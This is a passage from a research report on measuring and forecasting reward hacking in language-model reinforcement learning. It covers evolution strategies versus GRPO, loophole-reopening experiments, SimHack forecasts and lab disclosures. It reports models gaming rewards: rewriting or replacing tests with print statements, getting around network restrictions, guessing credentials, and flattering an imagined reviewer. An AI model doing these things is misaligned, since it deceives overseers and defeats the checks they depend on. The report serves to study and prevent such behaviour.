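If the straight path fails, the experimenter can look for a curved one. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues build one from many small steps in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2026). At each step they move part of one network slightly towards the other, rescale those weights to restore their original spread, and train briefly until the loss is low again. They work through the layers from input to output. The rescaling is necessary because averaging unrelated weights shrinks them. For example, an equal average of two independent sets has half the variance of either.

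On a standard image task, the highest training loss along the path was 0.006, compared with about 2.3 for an untrained network. In four runs of an earlier method, the highest losses ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. Yao and colleagues adapted the step-by-step approach to a model that generates images and one that matches images to text. They had to replace plain gradient descent with the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight.

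For exploits, the experimenter would use the proxy reward in the brief training at each step and record the exploit rate at every point. Finding a path is only weak evidence that an exploit is broad, because these methods connect many pairs of networks and a path can be extremely thin. Failing to find a path is also inconclusive, since a better search might have found one.

A collapse on the straight path means even less for models that were pretrained separately, because their hidden units may serve the same functions but be arranged in a different order. Theus and colleagues found straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 language models after matching up the models' parts.

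### Evolution strategies as a test of breadth

Evolution strategies (ES) build the noise test into training. At each step, the algorithm makes N noisy copies of the model, scores each copy, and moves the weights towards the noise that scored well:

θ ← θ + (a/N) × Σ Zᵢεᵢ,

where εᵢ is the noise in copy i, Zᵢ is its reward after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and a is the learning rate. On average this climbs the smoothed reward E[J(θ + σε)], where σ is the noise size. A solution that works only at one exact setting of the weights will score badly.

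Consider a bell-shaped peak of height H and width w in d directions. Smoothing reduces its height to

H × (w²/(w² + σ²))^(d/2).

With d = 100, the reward of an exploit with a width of 5σ drops from 1 to 0.14, while the reward of an honest solution with a width of 20σ drops only from 0.8 to 0.71. Ordinary gradient training would favor the exploit if it found it, but ES would favor the honest solution.

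Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, found less reward hacking with ES than with GRPO. In September 2025 they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer briefly, with the reward

−|length of the answer − length of a correct short answer|.

The training set had two prompts. One asked for 3 + 5, and the other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can. The short answers were "8" and "No". The reward doesn't depend on correctness, so any single character earns full reward on the first prompt. Each setting had four seeds and 1,000 iterations, and both methods sampled 30 responses per prompt at each iteration. The test used eight new prompts and 20 responses to each.

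| Method | Mean reward | KL divergence from the starting model | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.867 | 0.861 | In some runs |
| GRPO, penalty weight 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | In some runs |
| GRPO, penalty weight 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | None |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.274 | None |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.813 | None |

The hacked models gave short strings of meaningless symbols. Qiu and colleagues left these models out of the averages, so the first two rows describe only the GRPO runs that did not hack the reward. Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES avoids hacking because a hacked solution usually has few good solutions around it, but say their account of how ES smooths the reward still lacks direct evidence.

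Several other explanations fit the same results. The most likely is that ES rarely discovered the exploit. Qiu and colleagues had each noisy copy give its most likely answer, while GRPO samples every token at random. A meaningless symbol with a 1% chance will turn up often in GRPO's samples, but a noisy copy produces it only if the noise makes it the most likely choice. Qiu and colleagues note that sampling at each token makes it easier to find a single hacking action. If so, the two methods differed in initial exploit probability, and the exploit could still be as broad as the honest solution.

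ES may also have changed the model's behaviour less. Models trained with GRPO hacked the reward only with little or no KL penalty, and the main experiments used the highest of the four GRPO learning rates tested. At the two lowest rates, the model's answers stayed close to the starting model's. The KL figures also suggest that ES changed behaviour less, though they exclude the hacked runs. However, this does not hold in general. Hoy and colleagues found that training on mathematics shifted the model's answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 nats under ES and 0.01 under GRPO.

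The weights also move much further under ES than under GRPO. Hoy and colleagues measured ES updates 87 to 107 times as long as GRPO's, and *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports drifts about 1,000 times as large. Most of that movement is a random walk. Hoy and colleagues predict that its squared length is a²dT/N after T steps with d weights. For their settings (a = 0.00075, N = 30, 100 steps and about 4 billion weights), this gives a length of 87, and they measured 87.28. On ordinary tasks, they still found no barrier at the five points they tested along the straight path between the ES and GRPO solutions.

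The difference could also be partly due to chance. Qiu and colleagues don't report how many runs hacked. Even if three of the four GRPO runs at one setting hacked and none of the four ES runs did, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.14.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked solutions are narrow | Add noise of size σ to hacked and honest GRPO models | The hacked models lose much more reward |
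| ES rarely discovers the exploit | Let the noisy copies sample their answers | ES starts to hack |
| ES changes behaviour less | Compare the methods at equal KL divergence | The difference disappears |
| Chance | Repeat each setting with 30 seeds | The difference disappears |

The first experiment is the most direct and needs no further training. Starting ES from a hacked model would be a good follow-up, because the model would not have to discover the exploit. If ES moves the model from the exploit to honest answers that earn the same reward, a difference in breadth is a likely reason. If the model keeps exploiting, the exploit is broad enough to survive noise of the size ES uses.

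### Closing the loophole and opening it again

The remaining test asks how completely a model leaves an exploit once it stops paying.

1. Train a model until it exploits the reward in most rollouts.
2. Close the loophole, and continue training for D steps with everything else the same.
3. Reopen the loophole, and count the steps until the exploit passes the onset threshold again.
4. Do the same with control models that trained for equally long but always with the loophole closed.

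The saving is the control models' average onset time minus the exploiting models' average return time. The timing can follow *Lost but not erased* (2026), which tested whether speech models relearn a forgotten language faster. It measured performance every 100 steps, used linear interpolation to estimate when performance crossed the threshold, and calculated confidence intervals by resampling the seeds. Exploits that take over within 100 steps would need more frequent measurements. Runs in which the exploit never returns are censored.

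No published study appears to have closed a loophole in this way and then reopened it, but there is reason to expect the exploit to return quickly. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then continued training on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules, but could still interpret them in a text until they had trained for orders of magnitude longer. The time to suppress the behaviour was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time to lose the underlying representation was inversely proportional to its square.

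The experimenter should therefore try several values of D. A quick return to the exploit would be unsurprising after 50 closed steps, but after 5,000 it would suggest that the model had kept most of what it needs to exploit the reward. Regularisation has to be the same throughout, because Luo and colleagues found that weight decay speeds up the loss of representations, while regularising towards the pretrained weights delays or prevents it.

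A model may return to an exploit quickly because it still exploits occasionally, so a fast return doesn't prove that the exploit is broad. If closing the loophole leaves the exploit in 0.9% of rollouts, ten times the original rate in *Steering RL Training*, and the wait is inversely proportional to that rate, the return will take a tenth as long for that reason alone. Even a few earlier examples can matter, as they did for the models that Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned.

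In the run_tests() environment, how the experimenter closes the loophole also matters. If the environment ignores the model's test function, a correct program with rigged tests still earns 3.5, so the model can keep rewriting the tests without losing reward and cheat again as soon as the loophole reopens. Penalising every rewritten test would remove the habit, but it would also train the model against the exploit directly. Because the two versions test different things, an experimenter with enough compute should run both.

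Honest ability affects the timing too. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, two models tried from the first step to rewrite the tests, mostly failed, and turned to honest solving after about 10 steps. After about 25 steps they returned to rewriting and succeeded by replacing the checks with print statements. This happened with all five seeds. When the experimenters limited how many correct answers could count towards each update, the models returned to rewriting sooner under lower limits. A model that improves at honest coding while the loophole is closed should therefore take longer to return to exploiting it, so the control models need a clean reward similar to that model's when the loophole reopens.

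The closed and open environments should also look alike in every other respect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) repeatedly trained models into and out of misaligned behaviour. At first, a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the lengths were matched, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

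## Carrying measurements from small models to frontier training runs

Developers of the largest models can't repeat most of these experiments at full size. They may train such a model only once, on a changing mix of many environments, so they can't compare ten seeds of one recipe. The model may also find exploits that no small model would sample. Developers therefore have to estimate how often such a run reaches reward exploits by extrapolating from smaller models or by getting more information out of the single large run.

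### Forecasting onset with SimHack

The SimHack simulator, which Deng and colleagues published in October 2026, is the most direct attempt at extrapolation so far. It simulates the outcomes on each training problem rather than the model's weights.

For the run_tests() loophole, the simulation begins with 1,024 rollouts of the starting model on every problem. It converts the shares of correct answers and hacks into log-odds relative to other outcomes. If other outcomes are a thousand times as common as hacks, the log-odds of a hack start at −6.9. Sampled outcomes then change these log-odds at every step, and 100 simulated runs give a distribution of onset times.

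Deng and colleagues fitted the rule for these changes to real training runs. Let Δ be how far training has moved a problem's log-odds from their starting value. Apart from some smoothing over time, the update is

Δ ← Δ + η(AΔ + b),

where η follows the recipe's learning rate, and A and b depend on the outcomes just sampled. A amplifies or weakens changes that have already happened, while b can start new ones. If a hack starts at −6.9 and each step adds 0.1, hacks become as common as other outcomes after 69 steps.

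There are two behaviours to track on each of 992 problems, so estimating the effect of each one on every other separately would take nearly four million numbers for A and as many for b. Deng and colleagues instead give each behaviour on each problem short lists of numbers for how strongly it influences others and how strongly it responds to them. Multiplying one behaviour's influence list by another's response list gives the effect of the first on the second. They fit these numbers to the outcomes recorded at each step of the real runs.

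SimHack's forecasts for the 4-billion-parameter recipes were off by 11.3% on average, but this error may be mostly noise in the real runs. Deng and colleagues compared each forecast with the median of five real runs. Two such medians for the same recipe differed by 23.5% on average, so even a forecast exactly midway between them would have been off by about 11.8%. SimHack is therefore about as accurate as this test can detect. Its forecasts also have much less sampling noise than forecasts based on five real runs, because each is the median of 100 simulations.

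The ten 0.6-billion-parameter runs behind the simulator took about 133 A100-hours, less than three runs of the larger model take. Measuring the starting probabilities requires no training, but it takes about a million rollouts, roughly 20 times as many as a typical 4-billion-parameter run uses at the default settings.

Choosing task orders that delay hacking is a harder test of the simulator than forecasting onset for recipes picked in advance, because a search tends to select recipes for which the simulator predicts onset too late. Across the four chosen orders and four ordinary ones, the rank correlation between simulated and real onset was 0.79.

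### What the SimHack test leaves out

The small and large models in this test were both from the Qwen3 family and trained on the same problems with the same loophole. Both were trained through small sets of added weights, with their "thinking" mode turned off, and the larger had only about seven times as many parameters. The result shows that hacking can spread between problems in a similar way at two sizes of one family, but not that it does so in another family or a much larger model.

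SimHack also can't simulate a problem that was missing from its reference runs, because it has no influence or response numbers for that problem. To forecast a frontier run this way, a developer would first have to train smaller models on the same environments, including ones those models can't solve at all.

Exploits that never appear in the initial sample are also hard to forecast, because the result could depend heavily on an arbitrary choice of starting rate. If a problem shows no hacks in 1,024 rollouts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The simulator replaces the zero with a small positive number, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. Using 0.1% instead of 0.0001% raises the starting log-odds by 6.9, or 69 steps at 0.1 per step.

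### Models with similar abilities and different habits

EleutherAI found large differences between model families. It first trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on the djinn coding problems. It tried single attempts, multiple attempts with feedback, and various exploit mixes and hyperparameters. In its example run, the gap between the rewards from the vulnerable and secure checkers grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself.

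It then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 other types. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B showed similar ability, each finding about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20B still exploited the checker in about 25% of cases, while Qwen3-32B did so in fewer than 5%.

This contrast comes from supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't establish that GPT-OSS would reach exploits faster in reinforcement learning. EleutherAI only suggests that the two findings about Qwen are related. Qwen3 models also aren't slow to hack in every setting. Qwen3-4B learned to rewrite run_tests() within about 100 steps, so a forecast has to consider the model and the loophole together.

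In the Reward Hacking Benchmark, Thaman found an even larger contrast, with exploits in 0.6% of evaluations of DeepSeek-V3 (95% interval 0.1–2.6%) and 13.9% of evaluations of DeepSeek-R1-Zero (10.0–18.5%). Both models have the same 671-billion-parameter architecture and the same pretraining. V3's later training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero was trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. They completed similar shares of the tasks (77.8% and 81.2%).

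A forecast based only on size and pretraining would have given both models the same exploit rate. However, Thaman tested finished models without training them on the benchmark, so the figures measure how often a model exploits a new environment. That is closer to the probability of an exploit at the start of training than to how often training runs reach an exploit. The two models also differ in their whole post-training pipeline, so reinforcement learning may not account for the entire gap in exploit rates.

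### Exploit rates across model sizes

Studies that compare several sizes disagree about whether larger models exploit more.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, using a weak judge to decide which criteria each answer met. Of the criteria the judge newly credited, the share credited wrongly began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes.

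*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied models that answer questions about images, found less hacking in larger models. The lowest rate was 11.9%, for a 32-billion-parameter model with clean data and the better of two reward designs, which took account of the answer. That design produced an average improvement at every size, but a reward based only on outcomes did not, even at 32 billion parameters.

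Prime Intellect compared models with 1 and 3 billion parameters in its keyword environment, with "silver" as the keyword.

| Added instruction | Steps to takeover, 1B | Steps to takeover, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 66 |
| Do not write about metals or metallic colours | 41 | 53 |
| You may optimise for any scoring patterns | 51 | More than 100 |

Prime Intellect concludes that the larger model hacks more slowly, but without an added instruction the difference was only two steps, which could easily be chance. The instruction about metals apparently sped up hacking in both models, perhaps by making related words more likely.

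These results don't support extrapolating a single curve to frontier models. Larger models can be better at honest work, which competes with an exploit, but they can also find or carry out the exploit more easily. Which effect is larger probably depends on the environment. When a flawed judge assigns the reward, for example, a better answer's score may be no harder to inflate.

### Rollouts, new exploits and harder tasks

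A larger run samples more rollouts, but it also divides them among more environments. Suppose a frontier run has 100 million rollouts spread evenly over 5,000 environments. An exploit that works everywhere and appears once in 100,000 rollouts would turn up about 1,000 times. If it worked in only one environment, it would have an 18% chance of appearing at least once in that environment's 20,000 rollouts. The small run in the earlier example, with 102,400 rollouts in one environment, had a 64% chance of finding the same exploit. A large run could therefore be more likely to find a general exploit but less likely to find a particular one that works in only a single environment.

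Large models can also find exploits that small ones can't attempt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model sometimes got around network restrictions during training and downloaded data that let it skip the assigned work. A small model that only writes one function per problem has no opportunity to do this, so running that experiment with more seeds would never reveal it.

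The starting policy matters too. In an experiment with a deliberately hackable reward, *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) found that models trained to reason before answering exploited it sooner than models that answered directly. Both ended near the maximum, so a short run would have exaggerated the difference. SimHack's reference runs had reasoning turned off, so they may be a poor guide to models that use it.

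Being able to solve a task honestly makes a model less likely to exploit it, but more capable models usually get harder tasks, which can cancel this effect. Thaman made the benchmark's tasks harder while leaving the available exploits the same. Successful honest solutions then took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. It rose from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five frontier models in games with planted hacks and also found more hacking on harder tasks for most models and games.

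Longer tasks had a similar effect in Thaman's benchmark. When the agent had to complete several steps in order, exploitation rose sharply at chains of five steps. The fifth step was the first that the agent couldn't check, which may matter more than the chain's length. Chains that Thaman built from much simpler tasks showed the same general trend, but their average exploit rate at five steps was 2.3% instead of 8.1%. Simpler tasks may therefore help predict which changes increase hacking, even when they give the wrong rate.

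### Forecasting the most exploitable tasks

A small sample of tasks can miss the few on which a model is most likely to cheat. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses a similar problem with harmful requests to a chatbot. Jones, Tong and colleagues estimate the probability that each request elicits a given behaviour, then use the highest probabilities in a small sample to predict the highest probability in a much larger sample.

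They convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and assume that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ falls along a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. In practice, this means that every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log p for the worst request by a constant.

The method could apply to exploits if training tasks replaced requests. Suppose the starting policy exploits the worst task in 100 with a probability of 0.1%, and the worst in 1,000 with a probability of 1%. Then −log p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. Extending the line gives the last two rows.

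| Number of tasks | Exploit probability on the worst task |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 12.9% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all sample sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

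If the wait for onset is inversely proportional to the starting probability, a tenfold error in that probability could turn a forecast of 100 steps into 1,000. The probabilities are also harder to measure for exploits, because a model can write a rigged test function in countless ways, whereas Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword directly from the model. Direct sampling would take about a million rollouts per task to see an exploit with a probability of one in a million.

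The method also assumes that the small and large samples come from the same distribution and that the model doesn't change. A new kind of environment breaks the first assumption, and reinforcement learning breaks the second. The forecast is therefore better for finding where exploits might start in a large run than for predicting whether they will.

### What laboratories have disclosed

The most detailed figures from real frontier training appear to come from Anthropic. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company rolled back three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding caveats to raise its score on a reward for honesty.

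In April, Anthropic stopped changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments. The flags covered broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as reward hacking, so the share with an exploitable reward is unknown. It could be lower than 10%, but the checks also missed some flawed environments, and human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some earlier warnings.

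Anthropic later trained a model on 80 real environments to study the effects of cheating. Some had been exploited in at least one real training run, and the others had been found hackable in a review. Accidental loopholes are therefore common enough that Anthropic could collect dozens of them. But Anthropic selected these environments for their flaws, so they can't be used to estimate how often training reaches an exploit.

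The system card for Mythos Preview gives rates per episode, based on several hundred thousand transcripts sampled from much of the training process. The model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. An automated reviewer flagged attempts to gain more access within the execution environment in about 0.2%. If the sample had 300,000 transcripts, 0.01% would be 30 successes, which could have come from 30 different environments or all from one.

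METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) shows how much reward hacking rates can vary between tasks. METR, which evaluates AI models, found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs by OpenAI's o3 across the HCAST tasks. On one task from another set, RE-Bench, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that hacking was more common on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function. METR measured these rates in evaluations rather than training, but an average over training episodes could hide similar differences between tasks.

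Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that some computer-use environments accidentally rewarded guessing credentials. Related hacking then appeared in environments held out of training. Anthropic checked all the computer-use environments in the training mix and removed the affected ones from later runs. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 successfully cheated in training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent Claude model.

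Other disclosures concern the consequences of hacking. According to Thaman, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that learned to hack in coding environments could go on to show deception and sabotage-like behaviour in some tests. This result is a reason to care how often training reaches exploits, but it doesn't provide an estimate of that frequency.

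Even a company's own records are hard to search. While investigating cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from training environments, evaluations and other logs. An earlier, narrower search had missed the transcripts of one of the four incidents.

Above all, a frequency estimate must include the cases in which training did not reach an exploit. No laboratory appears to have published how many environments it used, how many had an exploitable loophole, and in how many of those training never reached the exploit. A laboratory would also have to report any runs that had no exploits at all, the number of rollouts per environment, the onset threshold and the detector's error rates.

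### Treating environments as the units

A developer with only one large run could estimate how often training reaches exploits by counting environments instead of runs.

1. List every environment before training, including those that later turn out to be clean.
2. For each one, record the number of rollouts and the exploit's share at every step.
3. Mark the environment as exploited if that share passes the onset threshold, and as censored if its training ends first.
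4. Search a random sample of the unexploited environments for loopholes.

Suppose 60 of 2,000 environments reach onset, or 3%. Reviewers then examine 200 of the other 1,940 and find exploitable loopholes in 20. This suggests that about 194 of the unexploited environments have one, so training reached an exploit in 60 of roughly 254 vulnerable environments, or 24%. Sampling error in the review alone gives a range of about 17% to 33%. The 24% is more relevant to the dispute than the 3%, which is a share of the whole training mix and so includes environments without loopholes, which provide no evidence about whether exploits are hard to reach.

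Developers will often repair or remove an environment when hacking starts to rise, before it passes the threshold. Treating these environments as ordinary censored cases would make the estimate too low, since developers intervened because onset was likely. Researchers should report these environments separately and show the estimate with and without them counted as exploited.

### Dependence between environments

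Environments in one run are not independent. Several may share the same faulty checker, and all of them train the same weights, so a habit learned in one can spread to others. Let ρ be the correlation between two environments' outcomes over repeated runs of the recipe, where an outcome is 1 if the environment reaches onset and 0 if not. If every pair has the same ρ, m environments provide as much information as

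m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For large m this can't exceed 1/ρ, however many environments the developer adds. The table shows the effect on an estimated share of 3%.

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent number of independent environments, out of 2,000 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0.4 points |
| 0.01 | 95 | 1.7 points |
| 0.05 | 20 | 3.8 points |
| 0.2 | 5 | 7.6 points |

In the extreme case, a policy that learns to cheat cheats in every environment. If this happens in 5% of runs, the average share of exploited environments is 5%, but the share in any one run is either 0% or 100%.

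Researchers can account for shared flaws by grouping environments that share a checker or a template, then resampling whole groups when calculating the uncertainty. This can't account for shared weights, because they connect every group. A single run also gives no direct information about how much the total would vary in another run. The 3% therefore describes only that run, and a forecast for the next one needs a much wider range.

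A developer can measure the spread by reserving a random set of environments for testing. Since the model never trains on them, any rise in their exploit rate must come from training elsewhere. If the rate rises by 10 points in the test environments and 15 in the trained ones, spread probably accounts for about two thirds of the increase in the trained environments. Anthropic detected the spread of credential guessing in much this way, using held-out environments. EleutherAI has proposed a related method that uses easily hackable test problems as "canaries" to warn that hacking is emerging.

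To learn how much chance matters, the developer could also start several short continuations from one checkpoint, each with a different seed. Ten continuations that each last 1% of the full run would add about 10% to its training compute. They would show how much the number of newly exploited environments varies over that short period, but would underestimate the variation between complete runs, because all ten would start with whatever the model had already learned to exploit.

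## Combining the measurements in one study

No published study appears to have measured reach frequency, initial exploit probability, prior volume and local breadth on the same exploits. Results from separate studies are hard to combine because the studies use different environments and models and measure different quantities. A joint study is practical with a small network, since some random settings of its weights will already exploit the reward.

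### Three exploits in one environment

A study could use a panel with four lamps and a keypad with five keys, four of which each match a lamp. In half of the tasks, one lamp is lit, and the correct answer is to press its key six times. In the other half, no lamp is lit, and the environment picks one of the four lamp keys at random as the correct one, so an honest policy can earn the reward on at most a quarter of these tasks. The unlit tasks stand in for the hard problems on which Lyu and colleagues' policies learned to fool their judges.

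A correct answer earns a reward of 1. Because of a flaw, the checker also accepts certain six-key codes on any task. Every code includes key 5, which belongs to no lamp, so a code is never a correct answer. The policy is a small neural network that takes the lamps and the keys pressed so far as input and outputs a probability for each possible next key.

The study uses three codes, with roughly these target values:

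| Exploit | Example | Prior volume V | Initial probability p₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain code | 555555 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Mixed code | 552255 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Taught code | 225522 | 0.001% | 1% |

The plain and mixed codes differ only in volume, and the mixed and taught codes differ only in initial probability. If the study had just two exploits, one high on both properties and the other low on both, nobody could tell which property caused a difference in their results.

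The plain code should have the largest volume because random networks are more likely to compute simple functions, and always pressing the same key is about the simplest function possible. The experimenter sets the initial probabilities with demonstrations like those that seeded hacking in Khalifa and colleagues' models, and this leaves the prior volumes unchanged.

### The order of the stages

1. **Prior volume.** Draw 10 million random networks and record the keys that each considers most likely. A network produces a code if it types that code on all five possible panels. Choose the codes from this list, and avoid any that appeared fewer than 25 times.
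2. **Initial probability.** Train a starting policy to imitate honest answers mixed with the chosen codes. Multiply the probabilities of a code's six keys to get its exact p₀. Then build another starting policy with the mixed and taught codes swapped, so that a peculiarity of one code can't look like an effect of p₀.
3. **Pilots.** Train a few policies with the loophole closed, and set the horizon at twice the time the honest reward takes to level off. Anyone who set it by watching the exploits could tune the result.
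4. **Reach frequency.** Register the predictions, then run the seed sweep. Onset is the step at which a code makes up half of the answers to unlit tasks.
5. **Local breadth.** Take exploiting and honest models from the sweep and apply the noise test or estimate their LLCs. The expected reward can be calculated exactly here, so neither method needs rollouts.

Another pilot should use a checker that accepts any answer containing a 5. If training doesn't produce an exploit even there, finding no exploits in the main sweep is uninformative. Lyu and colleagues ran a similar check with a judge that accepted every unboxed answer, and their policy exploited it from step 150.

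The demonstrations may not produce the intended probabilities, so the experimenter needs a rule for rejecting a starting policy. Lyu and colleagues required the planned contrast to hold in at least 90% of resampled measurements. For one pair of patterns it held in only 55–66%, even after they rebuilt the policies, so they dropped the pair without training on it. In the keypad study, a sensible rule would be to rebuild the policies if the plain and mixed codes differ in p₀ by more than a tenth.

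### The arms

All the arms use the same tasks and starting policies, and differ only in what a code earns.

| Arm | What a code earns | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Open, one code at a time | 1 | 30 for each of the three codes |
| Open, thirty mixed codes at once | 1 | 30 |
| Closed | 0, like any wrong answer | 30 |
| Open but unrewarded | The average reward of the other rollouts in its group | 30 |

Comparing the open and closed arms controls for any use of the codes that would appear without the loophole. But the closed arm also trains the policy against the codes, because an answer that earns 0 is below average whenever another rollout in its group succeeds. Lyu and colleagues saw their planted phrases become rarer unless the judge accepted them.

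In the unrewarded arm, a code earns exactly the group average, so GRPO gives it a weight of zero. Comparing this arm with the open arm controls for drift, meaning changes in the codes' frequency that don't come from rewarding them. For example, the plain code might become more common because practising the honest task teaches the policy to repeat whichever key it pressed first. The gap between the unrewarded and closed arms shows how strongly training suppresses a code that has stopped working.

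Drift can be large. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews an experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) examines one candidate, the clipping rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% relative increase, a token at 50% can rise by 10 percentage points, but one at 0.1% can rise by only 0.02. This may favour what the model already tends to do.

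In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, a model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% after training with random rewards on questions made of random tokens, provided the prompts kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Without that instruction, accuracy never rose above 23% in 32 runs.

An exploit can become more common even when every training example is honest. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* generated answers with a prompt that encouraged hacking, discarded the hacks, and fine-tuned models on the remaining 146 honest answers with that prompt removed. GPT-4o then hacked more often, while GPT-4.1, which had hacked often from the start, hacked less. The study used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but its results are a good reason not to assume that an unrewarded exploit will stay at its initial rate.

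Each code also needs its own runs, because rewarding one exploit can change how often others appear. When Prime Intellect rewarded the word "Tuesday" in stories about a forest, the rates of nine other tracked words changed by more than 5 percentage points, with "iron" rising by 20. Rewarding "copper", which fits such stories better, changed almost nothing else.

### Reading the joint results

With 30 runs, researchers can reasonably call an exploit frequent if at least 20 runs reach onset, call it rare if at most 5 do, and treat 6 to 19 as undecided. The 95% intervals for the onset rate are 47–83% for 20 of 30 runs and 6–35% for 5 of 30, so they don't overlap.

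| Prior volume | Initial probability | Onset | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Frequent | Supports "broad" |
| High | Low | Rare | Exploration is the obstacle |
| Low | High | Frequent | The starting policy is responsible |
| Low | High | Rare | Something else blocks the exploit, such as competition from honest answers |
| Low | Low | Frequent | This recipe finds exploits whatever their volume |
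| Low | Low | Rare | Supports "narrow" |
| Low | Low | Rare for one code, frequent with thirty open | Narrow singly, broad together |

The interpretation of the top row is correct only if training reaches the plain code more often than the mixed code. If training reaches each code in 25 of 30 runs, the larger volume made no visible difference.

The experimenter can test the exploration explanation by raising the plain code's p₀ to 1% with more demonstrations and repeating its 30 runs. If onset becomes frequent, the policy had been sampling too few examples, but if onset stays rare, something other than exploration is limiting it.

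Replaying stored rollouts would show whether volume helps an exploit grow once the policy has found it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* trained two checkpoints of one model on identical responses with identical random rewards. With one set of responses, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With another set, they gained 2.9 and 13.7. The sampled responses therefore can't explain the difference between the checkpoints. In the keypad study, the experimenter could train copies of one starting policy on stored batches with equal numbers of plain or mixed codes. If the plain code spreads faster from the same number of examples, volume affects growth, not just discovery.

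The study needs the thirty-code arm because three exploits are too few to test whether many narrow targets together act as a broad one. If training reached each code in 5% of runs, independently of the others, it would reach at least one of three codes in 14% of runs and at least one of thirty in 79%. The demonstrations must include all thirty codes at about the mixed code's rate.

### Predictions to register in advance

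The experimenter should publish the predictions after measuring V and p₀ but before starting the sweep. The table gives the number of runs out of 30 that each of four simple accounts predicts.

| Account | Plain | Mixed | Taught | Thirty mixed codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume decides | 20 or more | 5 or fewer | 5 or fewer | 5 or fewer |
| The starting policy decides | 5 or fewer | 5 or fewer | 20 or more | 20 or more |
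| Exploits are isolated points | 5 or fewer | 5 or fewer | 5 or fewer | 5 or fewer |
| Training finds nearly everything | 20 or more | 20 or more | 20 or more | 20 or more |

The volume account predicts few onsets in the thirty-code arm because thirty codes at 0.001% have a combined volume of 0.03%. The starting-policy account predicts many because the codes' combined initial probability is 3%. This arm therefore distinguishes between the two accounts even if the plain code's result is inconclusive.

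If the plain code and the thirty-code arm both reached onset in 20 or more runs, while the codes stayed rare in the unrewarded arm, that would be strong evidence against the claim that gradient training rarely reaches exploits. Frequent onset for the taught code would be weaker evidence, because the experimenter made that code reachable. If the plain code and the thirty-code arm both had 5 onsets or fewer, that would be evidence against the claim that exploits fill wide regions that training often enters. If only the taught code reached onset often, that would suggest that both claims focus on the wrong property.

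Predicted onset times are a stricter test than counts. If the wait is inversely proportional to p₀, the taught code should reach onset in about a tenth of the time the mixed one takes. Before training, Lyu and colleagues recorded which pattern they expected to win and a 90% window for its onset. They named the winner correctly in nine of ten runs, and all nine onsets fell inside their windows. However, in all six runs with only two planted patterns, onset came at 62–73% of the predicted step. Errors that all go in one direction suggest that the formula is slightly wrong, and predicting only the winner would not have revealed them.

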